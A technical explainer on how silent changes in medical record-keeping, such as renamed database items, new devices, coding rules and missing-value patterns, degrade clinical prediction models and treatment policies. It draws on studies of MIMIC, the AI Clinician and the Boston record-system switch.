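# Silent changes in how inputs are recorded and the decay of learned policies

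## How an event becomes a model input

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to past data, that turns recorded inputs into actions. Examples include a hospital risk score that alerts a nurse above a set threshold, a program that recommends treatments, and an AI agent (a language model that operates software tools on its own) that reads a log file and issues the next command. Such a policy works from records of events rather than the events themselves, and the way people and machines produce those records can change while the policy stays the same.

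In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record software in its intensive care units, and the database item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045 (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*). A pulse of 88 is still recorded as 88, but under the new number. A model built on item 211 therefore receives a blank for heart rate, and because blanks are normal in hospital data, it still computes a risk.

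The recording rule is the process that turns an event into a stored input. It covers who measures the event, when, and with what device, as well as the code and field used to record it. A recording change is any change in that rule, whether or not the underlying events also change. Most of the well-measured cases come from medicine, where inputs pass through an electronic health record, the hospital database of charted measurements, orders, notes and codes.

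### From the bedside to the model

Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, split the path from a medical event to a finished analysis into six steps and identified thirteen places where bias can enter. Their list is based on experience with European general-practice databases, and they say that very little is known about the size of each effect. A heart rate measured in intensive care goes through much the same steps.

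Somebody first has to decide to measure. Heart rate is measured routinely in intensive care, but whether a general practice measures blood pressure depends on how it is paid. British payment rules promoted a yearly reading for the whole population, while the Dutch rules, as Verheij and colleagues describe them, rewarded readings only for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. A missing blood pressure reading therefore means something different in each country, and its meaning would change in either one as soon as the payment rules there did.

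The next step is the device that takes the measurement. Feldman, Rohan and Chawla note in *Discrete Heart Rate Values or Continuous Streams?* that nurses used to record heart rate by hand, whereas bedside monitors now collect it automatically. The same pulse now produces a stream of values instead of a handful. Blood glucose is trickier because a bedside check and a laboratory analysis can differ in accuracy but both be called "blood glucose". This example comes from *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which lists twelve things that model builders should not assume about what nurses chart.

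Charting adds its own conventions. Paper charts divided the day into hourly blocks, and the habit continued in electronic charts. According to the documentation of MIMIC, a research database of records from the same Boston hospital, an observation that a nurse enters at 04:23 often carries the time 04:00, and a nurse may confirm a 04:00 heart rate only at 04:40. Some American health systems tell nurses to chart only abnormal findings, and others make them confirm each normal one, so an empty field can mean that the finding was normal at one hospital and that nobody checked at another. The software may hide a field until another field has a certain value, or require an answer even when the question does not apply to the patient. Rossetti and colleagues warn that these settings can change monthly as the software updates.

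The value also needs a label. For heart rate this is an item number, and for a diagnosis it is a code, often from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Clinicians have some latitude in choosing a diagnosis code. Verheij and colleagues mention doctors who code depression as "low mood", which they link to how the doctors are paid. The label also includes the units. The temperature column in MIMIC's *vitalsign table* is in degrees Fahrenheit, with a warning that some entries may be in Celsius.

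Next, a query copies the values out of the hospital database. The same clinical fact can sit in several fields, and hospitals find it easier to add a new field than to remove an old one, so a query that found everything last year can miss half of it this year. Rossetti and colleagues give the example of an analyst who identifies cancer patients by their beds on ward 10 North, which everyone in the hospital knows is oncology. When a pipe bursts and the patients move to 10 South for two months, the analyst's definition fails during that time.

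The last step is to fill in missing values. Nestor and colleagues worked with 181 laboratory and vital-sign items, and more than 90% of the hourly values were missing. They used a common method, which carries the last value forward and adds a flag for whether anyone measured the item in that hour and the time since the last measurement. Each item thus becomes three numbers, for a total of 543 for every hour of a patient's stay. If an item disappears from the database, its flag is set to "not measured" and the time since its last measurement keeps increasing, both of which are valid inputs.

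*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) advises developers to handle missing values the same way during development as they will when the model is in use. This is sound advice, but the reasons values go missing also have to stay the same. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation study, states this assumption explicitly, and a change in how data are recorded can violate it.

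### What a record reveals about care

A laboratory value is in the record because somebody thought the test worth ordering, so the presence of a value is itself informative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia services. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' physical status scale) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

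In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well the circumstances of a laboratory test and its result predict survival. They studied 272 common tests and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals within one year, and checked whether each patient was recorded as alive three years later. Their first model used only age, sex, race and whether the patient had had the test. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether the test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival. Tested patients were usually less likely to survive, but they were more likely to survive for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

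The second experiment compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted three-year survival. The result included any "high" or "low" flag, and the timing included the hour, the weekday, and the gap since the same patient's previous test of that type. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). Timing helps predict survival because doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who are doing well. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

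We can infer little from the 68% about how a full clinical model would weight timing against test results, because Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude, with one type of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day. But the pattern held when they predicted readmission within 30 days instead, with timing predicting better than the test result for 56 of 70 tests.

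A model fitted to hospital test records learns the hospital's routines along with its patients' physiology. If the hospital moves its routine blood draws from 6 am to 4 am, a 4 am test is no longer a bad sign, even though the analysers, codes and patients are the same as before.

The CONCERN early warning system deliberately uses patterns in nurses' charting, such as extra assessments, to estimate a patient's risk. The *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 60,893 hospital stays and found a 35.6% lower risk of death where care teams could see the score. This is strong evidence that charting habits carry information about patients. But a new charting policy would directly change the model's main input, and the trial was not designed to test the effect of such a change.

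### Measuring whether a model still works

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. For example, if a model was trained on a city hospital's patients and the hospital then buys a group of rural practices, the model's inputs shift because the case mix changes. Case mix is the make-up of the patient population, including how ill the patients are.

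Three measures of performance recur in the evidence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calculates all three for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper applies the model to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, which means that a random woman with a malignant tumour would have a higher estimated risk than a random woman with a benign tumour 91 times in 100.

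Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk but underestimated those risks. It predicted about 353 malignant tumours, and 434 occurred, 1.23 times as many.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true cases. ADNEX flagged 578 women at a 10% risk threshold, and 414 of them (72%) had a malignant tumour.

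Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would flag nobody. A recording change that lowered every risk but kept that order could do similar damage, and a team that monitored only the AUROC would miss it.

Positive predictive value has the opposite weakness, since it can change when nothing is wrong with the recording. ADNEX caught 95% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 36% of the benign ones. If those rates held among 1,000 women of whom only 100 had a malignant tumour, the model would flag about 95 of the 100 and about 321 of the other 900. The positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 23% solely because of the change in case mix.

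### Recording changes and real changes

The best-known catalogue of dataset shift in medicine is *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. It sorts the causes into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. These categories can help a hospital find the source of a problem, but they don't separate cases where the patients changed from cases where only the records did. One way to separate them is to ask whether the stored input would still differ if the patient's condition and treatment were the same. If so, the recording rule has changed. Applying this test to the letter's examples gives the following groups.

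| Example | Category in the letter | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different X-ray scanners feed a hip-fracture detector | Technology | Recording |
| More sensitive troponin blood test | Technology | Recording |
| ICD-10 replaces ICD-9 | Technology | Recording |
| New or updated record software | Technology | Recording |
| Patients from groups that were scarce in the training data | Population and setting | Patients |
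| City hospital acquires rural practices | Population and setting | Patients |
| Model moves from academic to community clinics | Population and setting | Both |
| Statins come into wide use | Population and setting | Care |
| Pneumonia rates differ between hospitals | Population and setting | Patients |
| Seasonal influenza; the swine flu epidemic | Population and setting | Patients |
| Payment favours a sepsis diagnosis | Behaviour | Recording |
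| A celebrity's diagnosis brings in people without symptoms | Behaviour | Both |
| New sets of routine test orders | Behaviour | Recording |
| Surgeons' ink marks near skin lesions | Behaviour | Recording |
| Psychiatrists redefine autism | Behaviour | Recording |
| Competing definitions of sepsis | Behaviour | Recording |
| Radiologists over-rely on detection software | Behaviour | Care |

The letter's technology examples are all recording changes, and nearly all its population and setting examples are real changes. Its headings help least with behaviour, which includes both kinds. In the supplement, Finlayson and colleagues describe a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin near the lesion, although the lesion itself was the same. Statins, by contrast, changed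 how many people went on to develop heart disease, so a risk model from before their adoption can be wrong even when the records are flawless.

Some rows are debatable. A new order set leads to extra blood draws, so care does change a little, but the model suffers because a test no longer indicates that a doctor was worried. The supplement cites Agniel and colleagues for the claim that timing outweighs the result in up to 86% of tests, but the correct figure is 68%. The 86% is the share of tests for which the existence of an order was associated with survival.

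The letter opens with the sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020, which it presents as a case where the patients changed. The pandemic could also change patients and records at the same time. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that surgical patients in the first wave were sicker on the anaesthetists' scale, and that anaesthetists also began recording the score more often. After the second wave, the patient mix had almost returned to normal, but the score was still recorded more often than before the pandemic.

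### What makes a change silent

A change is silent when the system keeps running on valid-looking inputs and raises no error, even if people know about the change. American hospitals, for example, knew they would move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, but a model that read diagnosis codes could still run through the switch without an error.

Software raises an error when an input fails a check. If a column disappears from a table, most programs crash, and someone notices the fault that day. If the column is still there but empty, a model that fills in missing values will fill these in too. A body temperature of 37 in a Fahrenheit column would fail a crude range check, if one exists. A result from the more sensitive troponin test passes because it is an ordinary value for troponin, but its meaning has changed. According to the supplement, the older tests were positive almost exclusively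 in heart attacks, while the newer ones can be positive in a variety of conditions.

The model's output doesn't reveal the change either, since a risk model returns a number between 0 and 1 whatever goes into it. Rossetti and colleagues note that differences in how hospitals configure their record software may be invisible in exported data, so an analyst can study the model's input table and find no trace of the new setting. Predictions can still be checked against outcomes, but for a score that predicts three-year survival, the outcome in the Boston study, complete results aren't available until three years after the change.

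## Why a fixed policy fails when the recording rule changes

Let $Z$ be a patient's true condition, $X$ the record of it, and $Y$ an outcome that doctors want to predict, such as death within 30 days. The recording rule $g$ turns the condition into the record, $X = g(Z)$, and the learned policy $f$ turns the record into a risk estimate or an action, $f(X)$. Measurement is partly random, so $g$ may give two patients in the same condition slightly different records.

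Developers fit $f$ to the relation between $X$ and $Y$ in past data. That relation mixes facts about patients with facts about recording:

$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X=x)$$

Here $P(Y \mid Z=z)$ is the chance of the outcome for a patient in condition $z$. The other factor, $P(Z=z \mid X=x)$, is the chance that a patient with record $x$ is in that condition, and it depends on $g$. (The formula assumes that the record has no effect of its own on the outcome. That is true of a risk score nobody acts on, but not of a treatment policy.)

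Suppose a hospital replaces $g$ with a new rule $g'$, while patients fall ill and recover as before. $P(Y \mid Z)$ stays the same and $P(Z \mid X)$ changes, so the true risk for record $x$ changes, but $f$ still returns the old risk. The more sensitive troponin test changed the meaning of a positive result in this way.

In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Wan, Caffo and Vedula use "domain shift" to mean a change in how inputs or outcomes are measured or represented. If the recorded inputs change and the outcome does not change to match, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, which they call concept shift. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), Lasko, Strobl and Stead similarly argue that a prediction from the true causes and effects of a disease would not depend on where the data came from, but a prediction from observations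 does. They count the same hospital at a later date as a different site. By their account, Homer Warner's 1961 program, the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, already failed on outside data.

A new recording rule can harm a fixed policy in two ways. If $g'$ only relabels or rescales the old records, anyone who knows the new rule can translate the new records back, and a refitted model will do as well as the old one did. But if $g'$ gives the same record to patients who had different records under $g$, information is lost and even a refitted model will do worse.

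### An input that vanishes

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum, $b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$ Suppose $x_1$ is heart rate. If that field disappears and the software fills in a constant $c$, each patient's score changes by $b_1(c - x_1)$. If $c$ is a typical heart rate, the error is small for patients with ordinary heart rates and largest for those with extreme ones, for whom the field mattered most.

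One might expect the model to do no worse than if it had never had the input. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove that it can do arbitrarily worse than always guessing the average outcome. Their proof uses two related inputs, and it is easiest to follow with numbers put in. Let $X_1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$X_2 = -3X_1 + e_2, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + e_Y$$

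where both noise terms also have mean 0 and variance 1. The two contributions of $X_1$ to $Y$ cancel, which leaves $Y = e_2 + e_Y$, with variance 2. A model with both inputs predicts $3X_1 + X_2$ and has a mean squared error of 1.

Now $X_1$ goes missing and the software records it as 0. The old model's prediction is then just $X_2$, its error is $3X_1 + e_Y$, and the mean squared error rises to 10. Always predicting the average outcome would give 2, and the best model using $X_2$ alone would give 1.9. Lost information accounts for 0.9 of the increase, and keeping the old weights accounts for the other 8.1. Filling in the average of $X_1$ wouldn't help, because that average is already 0.

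The policy fails because it relied on $X_1$ to correct $X_2$. Something similar could happen with blood oxygen. A saturation of 97% is reassuring in a patient breathing room air, but much less so in one on a high flow of oxygen. If the oxygen-flow field goes blank, a model that relied on it may rate both patients as doing well.

### An input that shifts, stretches or gets noisier

A new monitor or laboratory method usually leaves the input in place but changes its values. A simple description is

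$$X = a + bZ + e$$

where $a$ is a constant shift, $b$ stretches or shrinks the scale, and $e$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, used this model to work out what happens when a risk model meets measurements unlike those it was built on.

Take a risk model with a single input, $\text{log-odds} = \alpha + \beta X$, where the log-odds are the logarithm of risk divided by one minus risk. If readings go up by $a$, everyone's log-odds go up by $\beta a$. All the risks are now wrong, but the patients are still in the same order. The same goes for a change of scale, as long as $b$ is positive. For an input that follows a bell curve in both groups, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ in patients with and without the outcome, the AUROC is approximately

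$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{b^2(s_1^2+s_0^2)+2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift $a$ does not appear at all, and without noise $b$ cancels. Noise is what damages the ranking.

Luijken and colleagues then simulated the effect in 10,000 repetitions, using 2,000 patients to build each model and 2,000 to test it. The calibration slope in the table is the factor by which predicted log-odds must be multiplied to match the observed outcomes, so 1 is ideal.

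| Measurements after development | AUROC at development | AUROC afterwards | Calibration slope | Average level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Shifted up by 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | Odds about 17% too high |
| Noisier | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | Correct |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | Correct |

About half the simulated patients had the outcome. With a calibration slope of 0.38, patients with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 70%. More precise measurements improved the ranking but left the predictions too close to 50%, so patients with a predicted risk of 60% had an actual risk of about 78%. A hospital that buys better equipment can therefore worsen a model's calibration.

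In a linear model with several inputs, a shift in one input still changes every patient's score by the same amount, but a change of scale gives that input more or less weight relative to the others, which can reorder the patients. A shift that affects only some patients, say because half the wards have new monitors, acts much like noise.

Using a model can also change how its inputs are recorded. Luijken and colleagues describe doctors who learn that a score uses body weight and start weighing the patients they are worried about, while still accepting self-reported weights from the rest. In a simulation where measurements became more precise only for patients who later had the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.730, but the calibration slope was 1.29 instead of the ideal 1.

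These figures come from simulations with one input, where the effects were largest. When the model had two inputs and one kept its old measurement, performance declined less. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* notes that earlier work had measured such effects when researchers validated a model on outside data, but not when a hospital put one into use.

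### A changed pattern of missing values

A vaccination field led Zhou and colleagues to study missing data. A regional healthcare provider's records marked 40.5% of the 121,329 adults tested there for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although public health data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had got their shots at pharmacies or stadiums, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded share would jump without any change in the patients.

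Suppose that a share $q$ of patients are vaccinated and the record misses a share $m$ of them. Everyone with the mark is vaccinated, but so are some of the patients without it:

$$P(\text{vaccinated} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{qm}{qm + 1 - q}$$

If 80% of these patients were vaccinated, about 66% of those without a mark were vaccinated. With an intake form that recorded 95% of vaccinations, the figure would be 17%. A model fitted to the old records would treat an unmarked patient as probably vaccinated, which would usually be wrong with the new form.

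"Not vaccinated" and "not known" look the same in this field. Zhou and colleagues prove that if each value came with a flag for whether it was missing, the relation between the flagged record and the outcome would stay fixed, provided that values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded variables. Hospital data often break that condition because doctors order many tests on suspicion, a problem Lasko and colleagues discuss as informative missingness. When doctors' ordering habits change, the flag indicates something different about the patient.

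How much a recording change hurts depends on the model. In one simulation, two inputs were copies of the same underlying fact, and one copy was usually missing from the old records and the other from the new ones. The old linear model's squared error was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, worse than guessing the average, compared with 0.18 for a linear model fitted to the new records. A more flexible decision-tree model lost no accuracy, presumably because it could use whichever copy was present. In another simulation, where the inputs were not interchangeable, the tree model's error was more than twice that of a refitted one.

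It is impossible in general to work out $m$ from the records. If half the patients have a condition and clerks record half of those cases, 25% carry the mark, and the same happens if a quarter have the condition and clerks record every case. But to adapt a model, it is enough to know how the recording rate has changed:

$$\frac{1-m'}{1-m} = \frac{P'(X \neq 0)}{P(X \neq 0)}$$

Both quantities on the right can be counted without knowing outcomes. Zhou and colleagues use this ratio to correct a linear model. In the simulation with copied inputs, the correction reduced the error from 1.26 to 0.19.

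The true share $q$ cancels only if it has stayed the same. A rise in the mark from 40.5% to 76% gives a ratio of 1.88 whether the hospital has a new form or the region has had a vaccination drive. When Zhou and colleagues moved a mortality model between two real hospitals, which probably differed in their patients as well as their records, both corrections made it worse, lowering its AUROC at the new hospital from 0.593 to 0.540 and 0.555.

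### A code that marks different patients

The hardest change to spot is one that leaves every count the same. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain diagnosis code. Their risk of the outcome is 40%, and everyone else's is 5%. The model uses only this code to predict one of those two risks. Under a new coding rule, half the patients who had the code lose it, and an equal number who did not have it gain it. The patients who switch are typical of the groups they leave. The figures for 2,000 patients are as follows.

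| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 200 | 200 |
| Outcomes among them | 80 (40%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| Patients without the code | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Outcomes among them | 90 (5%) | 125 (6.9%) |
| Mean prediction | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Outcome rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Under the new rule, 100 of the coded patients still have a 40% risk and have 40 outcomes, while the 100 newly coded patients have a 5% risk and have 5, for a total of 45 outcomes among 200 patients. The uncoded group now includes the 100 patients who lost the code, who have 40 outcomes, and 1,700 others, who have 85, for a total of 125.

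For a model with only two possible predictions, counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + P(\text{code} \mid \text{outcome}) - P(\text{code} \mid \text{no outcome})\right)$$

Under the old rule, 80 of the 170 patients with the outcome had the code (47.1%), as did 120 of the 1,830 patients without the outcome (6.6%), which gives an AUC of 0.70. Under the new rule, the shares are 26.5% and 8.5%, which give an AUC of 0.59. A nurse who visits every coded patient still makes 200 visits, but she now reaches 45 of the 170 patients who need her, down from 80.

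To detect this change, somebody has to match outcomes to individual patients' codes or read charts to see who is getting the code. Inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal it. The code is exactly as common as before, so the predictions and anything computed from them have the same distribution. A statistical drift test, which compares new data with old, would raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had happened. Comparing the mean prediction with the outcome rate would not reveal the change either.

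Real models have more inputs, so a monitor has more data to check. If the code is for diabetes, the coded patients' blood sugar and prescriptions would probably look different after the swap, and a test that compared inputs jointly might detect the change. Tracking the same patients over time would also show codes appearing and disappearing. But these checks work only if some other part of the record reveals the swap.

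Matching outcomes to codes would show that the risk among patients with the code had fallen to 22.5%, but not why. A better drug for the coded condition could have the same effect. In this example, the overall outcome rate distinguishes the two causes. A drug that lowered the coded patients' risk to 22.5% and did nothing for anyone else would reduce the overall rate to 6.75%, whereas the swap leaves it at 8.5%. In practice, several things change at once. Luijken and colleagues warn that when a model does worse in a new setting, the usual statistics cannot separate a difference in patients from a difference in measurement.

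### Policies that choose treatment step by step

A treatment policy acts on a patient, gets a new record and acts again, so one misread record can affect everything that follows. The AI Clinician, a well-documented example, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), which here means working out from past treatments and outcomes which action has the best long-run result in each situation.

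*Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski's 2019 doctoral thesis, explains how the system works. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and averages or adds up the charted values in each block. An algorithm then sorts the blocks from the MIMIC training data into 750 clusters of similar values, which are the "patient states". Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five dose bands for fluid with one of five for vasopressors. The reward is 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death. The system uses these rewards, and counts of how patients moved between states after each action, to find the best action for every state.

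The finished policy is a list of 750 actions. For a new patient with charted values $x$, the program finds the nearest cluster centre $c_k$ and looks up the dose:

$$s(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert x - c_k \rVert, \qquad \text{dose} = \pi(s(x))$$

Komorowski acknowledges that a patient's true condition is only partly observable, but simplifies the problem by assuming that the state consists only of what is in the electronic record, which in the notation used here means setting $Z$ equal to $X$. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that the states are also memoryless. Apart from running totals such as fluid balance, nothing from earlier blocks can offset a misleading value in the current one.

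It follows from this design that a recording change can give the same patient a different dose. Suppose a new device adds $\delta$ to the standardised value of one variable, $j$. A patient in state 1 moves to state 2 if

$$2\delta\,(c_{2j} - c_{1j}) > \lVert x - c_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_1 \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side measures how much closer the patient was to the old centre. A tiny change in $x$ leaves a patient well inside a cluster where they are, but it can move one near the edge to another cluster, and the dose may then jump. Doses can differ greatly between states. In state 300 the policy recommends 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, while in state 722 it recommends the same amount of fluid with the highest vasopressor dose. The distance also gives every variable equal weight, so a change in how the laboratory reports magnesium can move a patient as easily as a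 change of the same standardised size in blood pressure.

A wrong dose then affects the patient's real condition, because the condition in the next block, $Z_{t+1}$, depends on both $Z_t$ and the dose. Since the dose depends on the record, a change in recording alone ends up changing the patient's condition, and the next recommendation starts from that changed condition.

These are deductions from how the system works, and the measured evidence is more limited. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stress that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was far from ready to direct treatment.

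The most direct evidence is a test in Komorowski's thesis that deleted values at random from the records of a large group of American patients. Deleting 10% of the values moved 28% of the records to a different state, and deleting 20% moved 43%. But many states share the same recommended action, so fewer than 28% of the doses may have changed in the 10% test, and the thesis does not report how many did. A real recording change would also be less random, and might remove one variable for every patient.

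The same thesis reports a real difference in recording in the British data to which Komorowski applied the policy. Some patients' vasopressor doses appeared to be in millilitres per hour instead of micrograms per kilogram per minute, and nothing in the data identified these patients. Komorowski excluded everyone with a recorded dose above 3, but smaller wrong entries probably remained. The top dose band starts at 0.45, so a pump rate of 1 mL/h would be mistaken for a very high dose. Vasopressor dose is also one of the variables that determine a patient's state, so such an entry could distort both the recommendation and the comparison with what doctors gave.

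The American data were messy too. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. Some units kept their drug or fluid records on paper or in other software, so a patient on a vasopressor could appear to be on none. The thesis excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units because they had too few drug or fluid records, and judged each hospital year by year because recording habits changed over time. This was sensible for a first test of the policy, but it means the good results come from the units with the most complete records.

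One test in Komorowski's thesis gives weak evidence that late laboratory results would do no harm. Because these results can take hours to arrive, Komorowski shifted the slower ones four hours later and estimated the policy's value again, on a scale from −100 to 100. The value barely changed, from 84.5 to 85.1. However, the estimate comes from reweighting past patients according to how closely their doctors' choices matched the policy. Komorowski calculates that a value of 84.5 would mean a death rate of 1.5%, in a group where 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, and calls this a clear overestimate of what the policy could achieve.

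## Replaced record systems and mismatched data pipelines

New record software can remove many of a model's inputs in a single day. In the best-measured case, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision in 2008. Bedside measurements, including heart rate, moved to new database tables under new item numbers. A model built on the old item numbers lost nearly all the information it had used to distinguish patients.

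### The Boston software change

To measure the damage, Nestor and colleagues trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones, as a hospital would have to. They needed restricted access to the true years of each stay, because the curators of MIMIC protect privacy in the public version by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The team used the first intensive care stay of every patient over 15 who stayed at least 36 hours, a total of 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012.

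Each model read the first 24 hours of a stay and made two predictions: whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did). The inputs were seven fields for sex and race and the 181 laboratory and vital-sign items. Nestor and colleagues prepared the 181 items in four ways:

- Raw inputs keep every database item separate, so the old heart rate and the new one are unrelated columns.
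- Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, reduces the 543 numbers for each hour to 68 weighted combinations.
- Automatic grouping looks up each item's written description in a large medical thesaurus, the Unified Medical Language System, and merges items that share a concept.
- Clinical concepts are 68 groups that experts drew up by hand. Items 211 and 220045 both count as heart rate, and the program converts the values in a group to one unit and averages them.

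They tried these inputs with four kinds of model. Two were standard: logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks that process the hours in order. GRU-D also handles missing values by letting an old measurement fade towards the average at a rate it learns from the data.

The team tested three training schedules. They trained each model only once, on data from 2001 and 2002, retrained it every year on the previous year's patients, or retrained it every year on all earlier patients. For comparison, they also split the patients at random regardless of date, which is the usual practice with MIMIC.

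The table gives the largest drops in AUROC for models retrained every year on the full history. Each figure is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

| Model | Death, raw inputs | Death, clinical concepts | Long stay, raw inputs | Long stay, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | None |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
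| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | None |

The drops in AUROC that people usually quote from this study, 0.29 reduced to 0.06 for death and 0.10 reduced to 0.03 for length of stay, are for the random forest, which had the most room to fall. Logistic regression on raw inputs fell by only 0.13 for death, but it averaged a poor 0.64 over the years, against 0.76 for the forest. Length of stay was hard to predict even with randomly dated patients (no model got above 0.71), so AUROC could not fall far before reaching chance.

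The patients and their care surely changed somewhat in 2008 too, but those changes probably account for only a small part of the 0.29 that the raw version of the random forest lost. They would also have hurt the version with clinical concepts, which lost only 0.06 on the same patients in the same years.

Besides translating old item numbers into new ones, grouping fills gaps, since a group has a value whenever any of its items does. The share of missing hourly values fell from over 90% to 78%. But grouping also loses some detail. One group, for example, averages finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose. Someone also has to draw up the groups again for every new system, which took clinical expertise in Boston and would elsewhere too.

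The automatic methods did worse. Models using the compressed inputs scored below those using raw inputs and also performed poorly in later years. This makes sense, because the compression picks out the patterns that vary most in the training data, and these came almost entirely from the old items. Grouping items by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM still did not recover.

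### Why retraining on all past data was slow to help

Most models using raw inputs did not adapt quickly, even when they were retrained every year on data that included patients with the new item numbers. GRU-D was the exception, but it began to recover only after about two years of new data. Nestor and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that GRU-D's handling of missing values may have helped, though they did not test the cause.

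A model that a hospital trains at the end of 2008 for use in 2009 would have training data from 2001 to 2008, with at most one of those eight years in the new format. The cohort averages about 1,800 stays and 135 deaths a year. For logistic regression and the random forest, the program joins all 24 hours of data into a single row of 24 × 543 = 13,032 numbers per patient. The model would have to learn what the new items mean from 135 deaths or fewer, while many hundreds of deaths in the old format would lead it to rely on items that no longer exist.

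The flags for missing values add to the error. Before 2008, few patients lacked a charted heart rate (item 211), and a model could learn to raise or lower its risk estimate when the value was missing. After the change, item 211 is missing for every patient, so the model applies any such adjustment to everyone.

Tuning probably favoured the old format too. For every model except GRU-D, the team chose settings such as tree depth by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training data and checking the AUROC on it. Just after the change, nearly all the patients in those checks came from CareVue, so the team would have chosen a setting that worked well on CareVue records even if it worked badly on MetaVision records.

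Dropping the old data, the obvious remedy, hurts performance at the time of the change. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), an early short version of the study, reports that the performance of random forests trained only on the previous year dropped suddenly during the switch, when that year's data was still in the old format. Performance stayed at the expected level throughout only when the models combined clinical concepts with training on all earlier years.

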